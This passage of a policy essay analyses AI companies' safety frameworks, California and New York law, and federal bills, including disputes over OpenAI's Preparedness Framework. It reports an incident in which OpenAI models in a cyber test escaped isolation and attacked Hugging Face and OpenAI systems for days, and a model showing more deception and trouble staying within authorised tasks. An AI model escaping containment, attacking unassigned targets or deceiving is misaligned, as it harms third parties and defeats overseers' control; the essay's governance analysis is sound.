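The statutes also limit the harm to cases where a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evades the control of its developer or user. The risk must be foreseeable, and the model must contribute materially to the harm. Information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count, nor does lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

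Suppose a model acting on its own carries out a cyberattack that destroys $5 billion worth of property and kills nobody. California law classes the risk of such an attack as catastrophic. But the damage is far below the financial threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and few people would call it a fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

If automated research let one country overtake all others in military technology within a year, that could well be catastrophic in Anthropic's plain sense of the word. But the statutes would cover it only if it led to a single incident of a kind they list.

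The law's definition covers smaller disasters than the voluntary policies do, but the policies also cover slower or more diffuse ones. OpenAI makes stronger commitments in its voluntary framework than the law requires, but the framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm. The common description of the voluntary policy as stricter than the law is therefore only partly right.

In its June proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. This is reasonable, because a court can count deaths and property damage much more easily than it can judge whether global systems have been destabilised. But it also means Anthropic's policy staff and its safety researchers can use "catastrophic risk" for events of very different sizes.

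### What the split does to the shared text

Anthropic defends the separation by saying it wants its voluntary policy to focus on the measures it considers most important, not on every legal obligation. The separation also helps regulators, who get a document that follows the law's list of topics, and engineers, who do not have to search a legal text for the rules that matter to them.

Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the document a court can enforce may also let a company set goals it cannot guarantee it will meet. If every sentence in the voluntary policy could lead to a penalty, lawyers would probably delete the ones the company was least sure of keeping. Anthropic might never have included its roadmap goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", in an enforceable document.

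The argument against the split is that it puts the most demanding promises where regulators have the least power over them. For example, if OpenAI broke its promise in the Preparedness Framework to halt development of a Critical model, California could not easily argue that the company had failed to comply with its legal framework, because OpenAI has identified a different document as that framework. A state lawyer might reply that the two documents are connected, since OpenAI writes that together they "describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers of the compliance framework to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. But a reference to another document does not clearly make every promise in it enforceable. Critics who have accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 face similar questions about which text binds the company.

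The law partly covers the voluntary documents. California and New York ban misleading statements by developers about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it could therefore face a penalty. The protection is limited, because a sincere promise that the company later breaks is not necessarily misleading when the company makes it. The bans also use the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, so they might not cover claims about a slower kind of disaster.

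The split also makes the test of precision harder to pass, because the different groups' versions may lose their connection to a common text. OpenAI's versions are still closely connected in biology, where their thresholds nearly match, but less so where their promises differ. A regulator who read only the compliance framework would not learn about the promise to halt development, and a member of the public who had heard of that promise might assume the state could enforce it.

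The companies do not always clearly distinguish their voluntary policies from the frameworks the law requires. Anthropic's web page about its voluntary commitments lists the Responsible Scaling Policy and the compliance framework under one heading, although the law requires the compliance framework. Each company could fix this simply by marking which promises in its voluntary policy also appear in its compliance framework. Readers could then see which promises a state can enforce, and the company could keep its more ambitious goals.

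### Federal access and federal bills

The federal government has so far relied more on access to models than on companies' frameworks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary arrangement letting the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Officials using these powers can judge a model directly, without first establishing what its developer promised.

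Anthropic's June proposal for a federal law would cover more models than California's law does. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test could cover well-funded companies with too few customers to meet California's revenue threshold.

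Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer (December 2026) compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would leave to the companies:

| Proposal | What it would add | Likely effect on companies' own standards |
|---|---|---|
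| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Companies would probably continue to write most of their own |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Officials would have to decide what is safe enough to release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Officials could impose limits that no company had chosen |

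The MONITOR Act would do the most to replace a company's judgement at release. Its regulator would have to decide whether a risk was low enough, not just whether the developer had followed its own framework. The SAFE AI Act would give the government more influence earlier, while a company was still developing a model. Under either bill, companies could keep using their frameworks internally, but the wording of those frameworks would no longer determine what the government accepted.

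None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so companies would still have to publish frameworks in California and New York. None is law yet, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

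## Two disputes over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it. The accusation depended on how to read one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, critics returned to that row and the one below it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

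On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do either. The model was the first to reach the pass mark on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and in one of them it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and the model solved none of the challenges in a test of realistic multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular. OpenAI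 applied the High rating anyway because it could not rule the capability out.

According to the table of thresholds in OpenAI's framework, a High rating in cybersecurity requires security controls, protection against misuse and, for "large-scale internal deployment", "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. The High rows for biology and AI self-improvement don't require safeguards against misalignment. The cybersecurity row presumably does because a model that is good at hacking could use that skill against the company running it.

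Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. The group said this broke both OpenAI's framework and the state law that requires developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the table and said it was "confident in our compliance".

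OpenAI had set out its own reading in a note in the system card. It had "recently realized" that the wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The two readings lead to opposite results:

| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
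|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI must have the safeguards | When it uses a High model internally on a large scale | When that model also has long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex meet the condition? | Yes, because OpenAI treated it as High | No, because indirect tests and expert judgement found no such autonomy |
| Result | OpenAI broke its framework | OpenAI followed its framework |

### Which reading fits the text

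OpenAI's phrase appears in the table's column on risks. There, OpenAI warns that a model with both hacking ability and long-range autonomy could get past the company's controls, and so compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The next column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so OpenAI can argue that the safeguards against misalignment respond to that particular risk and have no purpose when it is absent.

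The Midas Project can reply that the column listing OpenAI's duties contains no such condition. An appendix to the framework also fits the group's reading better. It lists arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough, including that the model cannot act autonomously. If the duty applied only to High models that can act autonomously, OpenAI could never use that argument for a model the duty covered.

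The appendix also makes the disagreement narrower than it first appears, since a lack of autonomy helps OpenAI under either reading. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have to demonstrate that the model lacks autonomy and submit the evidence to its Safety Advisory Group, while under OpenAI's, the company has no obligation until someone finds that the model is autonomous. The readings therefore differ most when it is unclear whether the model is autonomous.

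In February nobody was sure whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "robust evaluations" for this and relied on substitutes, such as a test of how well models work at a computer's command line. Elsewhere in the system card, it wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers also saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. None of this shows that the model could run an attack from start to finish undirected, but it makes that harder to rule out confidently. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

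OpenAI assumed the model was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that well either. The two abilities overlap, since one way for a model to be High is to automate a complete cyberattack, and the framework gives a cyberattack as its example of what long-range autonomy makes possible. OpenAI might answer that escaping from a well-defended AI company takes more persistence than attacking a moderately defended network. That distinction is fair, but OpenAI had no good test for it.

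Another table in the framework, on abilities that OpenAI is still studying, adds to the confusion. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. GPT-5.3-Codex was High in both biology and cybersecurity, so this entry, read alone, would have required a report on two grounds. But the requirement appears under the heading "Potential response", and OpenAI may have meant it only for models it had already found to be autonomous.

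On balance, the Midas Project's reading of the provision's wording is better, though OpenAI's account of its purpose is plausible. The provision had drawn outside attention well before the dispute, when the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 version for prominently including misalignment during internal deployment.

OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, made this point in a post that Nolan's article quotes. He wrote that OpenAI was calling its criteria unclear when it should have admitted that it had neither followed nor updated its plan, and added that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI left the framework unchanged and published its clarification with the model.

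OpenAI was at least candid in the note. It also conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would be inadequate for a formal safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment. So by its own account it was not ready to meet the stricter reading, which gave it a strong reason to prefer the easier one. This does not show that it adopted the easier reading in bad faith.

The legal question stayed open. A representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project had good reason to treat the Preparedness Framework as the enforceable text, because OpenAI did not publish its separate compliance framework until 28 May. But OpenAI had called the Preparedness Framework ambiguous, and a court would have had to decide how to handle that. In contract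 law, judges sometimes interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it. A safety framework is not a contract, but if a court took the same approach, OpenAI's admission would count against it.

### The same table after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released and rated High in cybersecurity. The other was a more capable, unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

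Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* ..., reports that the models operated independently for days. Applied to the July incident, the February readings no longer diverge:

| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading in February |
|---|---|---|
| Did the models meet the condition? | GPT-5.6 Sol did, because OpenAI had rated it High | GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did, because it was High and the models had acted alone for days |
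| Result | OpenAI needed the safeguards if this was large-scale internal deployment | The same |

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that OpenAI had said in February its model lacked long-range autonomy. He said the model in the July incident "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now".

OpenAI could still argue that the breach did not occur during "large-scale internal deployment", because testing a model is not deploying it. The company had reduced the models' safeguards so that staff could measure their full abilities, and the framework calls for testers to use a version of a model that almost never refuses. In September OpenAI said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had suitable protections but had not applied them to the test.

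The framework gives tests some protection because it requires High models to have security controls during development, and its list of controls includes isolating workloads. But the duty to guard against a misaligned model depends on how the company is using that model, and nobody had defined "large-scale" or "deployment" precisely enough to show whether a test counts.

The incident also exposed a practical weakness in OpenAI's February reading. A duty that begins when a model has long-range autonomy works only if the company can detect that autonomy in advance, and OpenAI had said it lacked robust tests for this. In July the clearest evidence of autonomy was the breach itself. The Midas Project's rule would have applied as soon as OpenAI rated a model High. That rule might not have prevented the incident, since the test may have fallen outside it, but it would have pushed the company to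 prepare for misaligned models months earlier.

### Whether the models had reached Critical

Some critics thought that High was the wrong rating altogether. A Critical rating would have triggered OpenAI's promise to halt development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- **Exploits:** it can find previously unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them, "of all severity levels", in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
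- **Strategies:** it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal.

Johnston told Nolan that on "a plain reading" the July models had crossed the threshold, but also identified the best argument against this, which depends on the phrase "of all severity levels". Security specialists rank flaws by how much damage an attacker could do with them. The phrase could mean that a model must be able to exploit flaws of every rank, including the most serious, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core. The flaws involved in July may not have been that serious. The phrase could also mean that flaws of any rank count, in which case the severity of the July flaws would not matter.

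"All" fits the stricter meaning better. In the column on risks, OpenAI describes the danger as "exploits for all software", which also suggests a nearly universal ability. But under the stricter meaning, a real incident could hardly ever prove that a model was Critical, because an attacker uses only the flaws it needs. Only systematic tests could prove it, and OpenAI runs and interprets those tests. "Many" raises the same problem, because breaking into one company doesn't show what a model could do to others.

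The critics had a stronger case under the condition on strategies, which does not mention severity. The models had carried out an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had told them to make. The risk column gives an operation that uses previously unknown flaws as an example of a novel one, and according to Nolan the models had exploited such a flaw. It also lists the hacking of "OpenAI infrastructure" among the ways a Critical model could lead to catastrophe, and the models had compromised part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI had relied on the risk column to interpret its duties in February, so it could not easily dismiss it in July.

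The framework does not define "hardened" or explain how much better defended a "hardened" target is than the "reasonably hardened" ones in the High threshold. The incident was therefore good but not conclusive evidence that at least one of the models was Critical.

Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the Critical standard. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. It gave only an indirect answer for the unreleased model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), from 3 September, called another model the company's first to reach the Critical level, which implies that the deactivated one had not.

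OpenAI did not explain in either post how it had compared the July incident with the threshold. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had told Nolan that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about "how this threshold works".

The second dispute was also less clearly a legal one. In February Nolan had described OpenAI's safety commitments as binding under California law, but in July called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. OpenAI had published its compliance framework between the two reports, so critics had a weaker basis for claiming that a breach of the older Preparedness Framework was a breach of SB 53.

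### Pauses the framework did not clearly require

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week training pause after the incident covered reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to deploy and gave staff time to strengthen the systems they use to train and test models. Reuters reporter Seetharaman wrote that the company had paused "much of its model development". OpenAI later used the narrower phrase "certain frontier training", which included some of the training for Astra, its next major model.

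If the July models were only High, as OpenAI maintained, the framework did not require this pause, because the rule about halting development applies only to Critical models.

The finding about Astra is a better test of the framework. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI's concern about the model came from internal tests. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

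The framework uses the word "halt", not "slow", but OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. It could defend this in two ways. First, a statement that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level is not a finding that a model has reached it, although the framework calls for "extreme caution" even with models that the company expects to reach that level. Second, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which it does not have to publish or even finish building. The August announcement already contained a list of stricter controls, so on this reading a halt could begin and end on the same day.

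Outsiders could not check whether those controls met a standard for Critical models, because the framework describes safeguards only for High models and OpenAI had not finished rewriting it.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it carried out smaller ones and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the stronger security, and said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

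Most of the duties in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depend on what a model can do and whether the company is about to deploy it. In July, much of the danger came from how the models behaved during a test. The framework covers such behavior less fully.

### From Critical to public release

On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the operating system, it had gone from an ordinary user's privileges to full control, which was close to the severity that Johnston had suggested the threshold might require. OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra met.

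In its summary for general readers, OpenAI wrote that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The summary was simpler than the formal threshold and left out "of all severity levels", the phrase that had given the company the most latitude in July, though OpenAI repeated the full definition further down the page.

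The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after announcing that it might be Critical. The framework allows this because it requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model but does not ban it. A reader who remembered only the promise to halt might have expected a much longer delay.

OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and published some of the results behind that judgement:

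| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disallowed cyber requests refused when testers used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Share of tests, modelled on the July incident, in which the model went after off-limits systems | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements. But about one jailbreak in twelve still got past the model's own refusals in the first test, and the framework sets no maximum acceptable rate. OpenAI relied on other protections to catch what the model did not refuse, and at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The second result is encouraging, but a test modelled on one known incident may reveal little about how a model would behave in a different one. Stronger safeguards also had a commercial drawback. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that they might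 interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

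OpenAI's costly decision to shelve a model planned for October is some of the best evidence that safety tests can stop a launch there. It is weaker evidence for the framework, which sets no minimum standard for how well a model must stay within its instructions. "The bar" was an internal standard, so outsiders could not predict or check the decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and reported that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026), which may indicate roughly where the bar is.

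OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour. After release, it protects against misuse and misalignment. This approach fits the July problem better than the 2025 framework does because it treats research as a stage with its own dangers. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

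The April 2025 version of the framework still seems to be the latest. OpenAI was already rewriting the text in August, but the post is not a new version, and none appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page. If there is no newer version, the sentence that OpenAI called ambiguous in February and promised to make more explicit has stayed unchanged through a public accusation, a serious breach and the company's first Critical model.

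### A standard to argue from

In February, the Midas Project could point to a particular requirement in the framework and ask whether OpenAI had met it, which a general promise to be careful would not have allowed. OpenAI had to respond with its own interpretation of the requirement, and to defend that interpretation it had to rely on tests it admitted were weak. Five months later, critics could hold the company to that interpretation. Engineers and watchdogs were using the same text, and each group had a fairly exact version of it, as the test of precision requires.

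OpenAI decided every disputed point itself. Its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company also rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and decided which safeguards were enough for a Critical model. The framework gives outsiders no way to contest what a safeguard requirement means. Unless California's attorney general acts, neither dispute counts as settled.

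The second conclusion is stronger because the public record contains no decision that OpenAI changed in response to the critics' reading. It paused training after a breach, and it restricted Astra after its own tests. Still, the critics' reading was a useful warning. In February the Midas Project had identified weak protection against misaligned models inside the company, and in July a failure of that general kind did real damage. OpenAI would have lost little by treating the complaint as safety advice, even if its own reading of the text was right.

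Outsiders may soon have better evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside, under protocols that cover publication and dispute resolution. These assessors could give an independent opinion on whether a model has long-range autonomy, but they could not settle whether the safeguards depend on it. OpenAI could settle that by adding a few words to the safeguards column.

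## Coordination among competing companies

OpenAI could decide alone what its safeguards table means, but its framework also lets it lower its requirements if a competitor behaves recklessly. Anthropic has promised to do more if its competitors do. These clauses exist because one careful company can't protect the public from a careless one. They also make it possible to ask whether the frameworks affect how companies treat each other, since companies can publish similar documents and still behave very differently.

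### What the frameworks share

The companies agree most about which dangers matter. According to METR, eleven of the twelve companies with published policies cover biological or chemical weapons (all except Cohere), and six cover automated AI research. The format has also spread, though newer versions are often less detailed. When METR first compared the policies in August 2024, all three that it examined used capability thresholds. By December 2025, only nine of the twelve did.

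The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes guidance on what a framework should contain. Its members may agree on more than the public can see. Anthropic planned to give the Forum its confidential list of worrying capabilities, and OpenAI says it may use feedback from the Forum, among other bodies, when deciding which capabilities to track. Each company still sets its own thresholds.

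*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards, including the general standard ISO 31000 and one for medical devices. The memo notes, citing the Forum's work, that frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in their terms, processes and implementation.

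The frameworks are ahead of the standards in some ways. Several companies provide for outsiders to stress-test their models, which the standards rarely mention. Companies can also revise a framework in weeks, while ISO reviews its standards every five years. But the companies often do not define risk, explain why they chose a threshold, or say what a test result implies about how likely and how severe the harm would be.

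Frontier safety frameworks are hard to compare when their capability thresholds don't state the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold describes what a model can do. To know whether two companies' thresholds represent the same danger, a reader also needs to know how many people might misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend tying each threshold to likelihood and severity.

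Anthropic and OpenAI have both since moved from fixed lists of safeguards towards written arguments that the risks are contained. This makes sense when the technology is changing quickly, but it is easier to check two companies against one list than to compare two long arguments based on different evidence.

### One biological risk, several thresholds

The differences are clearest when the companies describe the same danger. All three of the thresholds below concern people without great expertise or resources who use a model to make a weapon:

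| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Gives meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Helps enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
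| Weapons covered | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | Also radiological and nuclear |
| Compared with | Not stated for this threshold | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

The comparison in the last row can determine the result. A model no better than the best chatbots of 2023 might help a novice much more than the tools of 2021 would, but no more than those chatbots would. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its biological threshold on new kinds of weapons, but gives no example for its threshold on known ones.

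Google DeepMind also measures expected harm, which depends on how many people try to make a weapon, while Anthropic and OpenAI mainly ask how much the model helps those who try. Suppose 100 small groups try each year, a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. Expected deaths rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a year. Google DeepMind's staff could reasonably call the extra 2,000 deaths severe. Anthropic's staff, using the same figures, could say that a group with a 99.7% chance of failure has not received significant help. If only one group were trying, expected deaths would rise by only 20 a year, although the model would help that group just as much.

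These numbers are invented, and no company publishes such a calculation with its threshold. But of the three, Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to what the Oxford memo recommends, because it combines likelihood and severity.

The word "critical" is even less consistent. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, including the one in the table, which is closer to OpenAI's High. Microsoft's Critical level includes a model that makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI's Critical level in biology starts much higher, with a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can make one without human help. The same model could therefore be Critical at Microsoft and only High at OpenAI, where the label determines whether the company has promised to halt development.

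The companies do not even share a category for cybersecurity. If Anthropic built a model with the hacking ability that led OpenAI to classify Astra as Critical, that ability alone would not cross any threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy.

### Copying and coordination

Coordination requires at least one company to act differently because of what another does or has promised to do, which is more than copying a competitor's useful idea. The frameworks contain good evidence of copying. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI writes that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for deciding which risks to track. Ideas have evidently travelled between several companies, not only from Anthropic to the others.

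Anthropic credits its policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI published its first version three months after Anthropic. But in autumn 2023 METR was also promoting the idea to the industry, and the British government had asked leading developers to describe their safety policies before its summit that November. The Seoul commitments then gave later adopters another reason to publish frameworks. Any of these influences could have led companies to produce similar documents even if Anthropic had published nothing.

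Records or testimony from inside OpenAI would be the best evidence that Anthropic's policy led OpenAI to write its own, particularly if they showed staff using Anthropic's policy to win the argument for one. A distinctive feature that spread from one text to another would also help. The footnote on reports is a modest example, but it shows influence on the design of a document OpenAI already had, not on its decision to write one.

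It is harder still to show that one company's protections led to another's. Several developers strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, the year Anthropic activated ASL-3. They may have followed Anthropic's example, or their models may have reached similar abilities at about the same time. Anthropic's influence would be more plausible if a competitor had added such protections while its tests still showed little risk.

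Companies can also experience similar failures without adopting a common response. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations during tests, as OpenAI's did in July. OpenAI then began requiring staff to stop a process if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a security alert about it is false. Competitors could easily copy this rule because its action and deadline are specific, but of the clauses discussed below, only one of Anthropic's might require them to.

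### Clauses that depend on competitors

A clause OpenAI added in April 2025 allows it to lower its requirements in an area of capability if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

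OpenAI's shorter account of its framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a competitor that "releases" a risky system. The framework itself also covers a competitor that has developed such a system but not released it, which outsiders would find much harder to check. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to that, but Fortune's description leaves out the clause's conditions.

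The conditions have two weaknesses. First, they require OpenAI to stay above the careless developer's level of protection but not to stay near its own previous level, so the least protective company effectively sets the minimum. Second, each company could add a little risk that it judges too small to be meaningful. If five companies each raised the risk by 2%, together they would raise it by about 10%.

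OpenAI may not need to invoke the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it considers, among other things, the risk from other companies' models. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor's release as part of an ordinary review. The framework requires a public announcement only for a formal adjustment, so outsiders might never learn how much the competitor's behaviour had influenced the decision.

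Anthropic's clauses, by contrast, describe when it would do more than its baseline commitments, which have been lower since it withdrew its promise to pause. An appendix to its policy sets out three such situations. In that appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Will it delay its models if necessary? |
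|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and a clear lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Overall protection at least as good as theirs | Yes |
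| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out the case that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is level with Anthropic or close behind. In that case, Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful, so the appendix does not require it to delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but it does not commit to one.

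In November, Anthropic told securities regulators that it had met the AI research threshold, partly because of what it expected from future models. If it will soon have a highly capable model, the first situation depends entirely on whether it has clear evidence about its competitors. OpenAI is advancing quickly enough that such evidence probably does not exist. The second situation probably does not apply either, because OpenAI says it is still working towards safety cases, its version of a strong safety argument. Anthropic could be close to the most serious threshold in its policy while neither clause that could delay its models applies.

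Google DeepMind ties its safety measures to those of competitors more loosely than OpenAI and Anthropic do. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. It did not list conditions, as OpenAI did, or describe the situations in which it would do more, as Anthropic did. This leaves it more freedom than either company and gives competitors little to respond to.

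### If a competitor released a dangerous model

Suppose a competitor released a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and users could easily get around its filters. OpenAI could, but would not have to, test the model, announce that it was lowering its own requirements in biology, and weaken its filters while keeping them somewhat stronger than the competitor's.

Anthropic could not weaken its filters without changing its policy, because it has promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against this danger. It lists these protections among the plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. Here Anthropic's policy is firmer than OpenAI's, although critics think it has been weaker since February. Google DeepMind could reconsider its measures, but its competitors could not predict from the 2025 wording whether it would.

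The result changes if the competitor's model can automate AI research. Anthropic would not have to delay its own models, because a single careless company would mean that its competitors were not all careful. It could go ahead by arguing that it was adding little to the existing risk, as long as its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approved the Risk Report. If OpenAI had a Critical model of its own, it could lower the standard its safeguards had to meet before it resumed development.

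Much of this coordination depends on facts that companies cannot easily establish about each other. Anyone with access to a public model can test its abilities and try to defeat its filters, but outsiders cannot check how well the company protects the weights or how it uses unreleased models internally. To show that it had a clear lead, Anthropic would need to know its competitors' training plans, which they have strong commercial reasons to hide. Even with full information, it is hard to judge which company's safeguards are more protective, because one company may rely on filters and another on restricting who can use the model.

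Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement. It hopes companies will invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety, meaning evidence that others can understand and check.

Such evidence could affect whether companies keep their safeguards. Suppose only Anthropic and OpenAI had models able to automate AI research. If each could show the other that its safeguards were strong, Anthropic would have to match OpenAI's protection, and OpenAI would have no grounds for lowering its own. If neither could, Anthropic would no longer have to match OpenAI, and OpenAI might try to use the exception that lets it lower its safeguards, though it would first have to confirm that Anthropic's were weaker. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which both sides may prefer restraint but each will choose it only if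 it trusts the other to do the same. Clauses that depend on competitors' behavior can't create that trust by themselves.

### Policies in China

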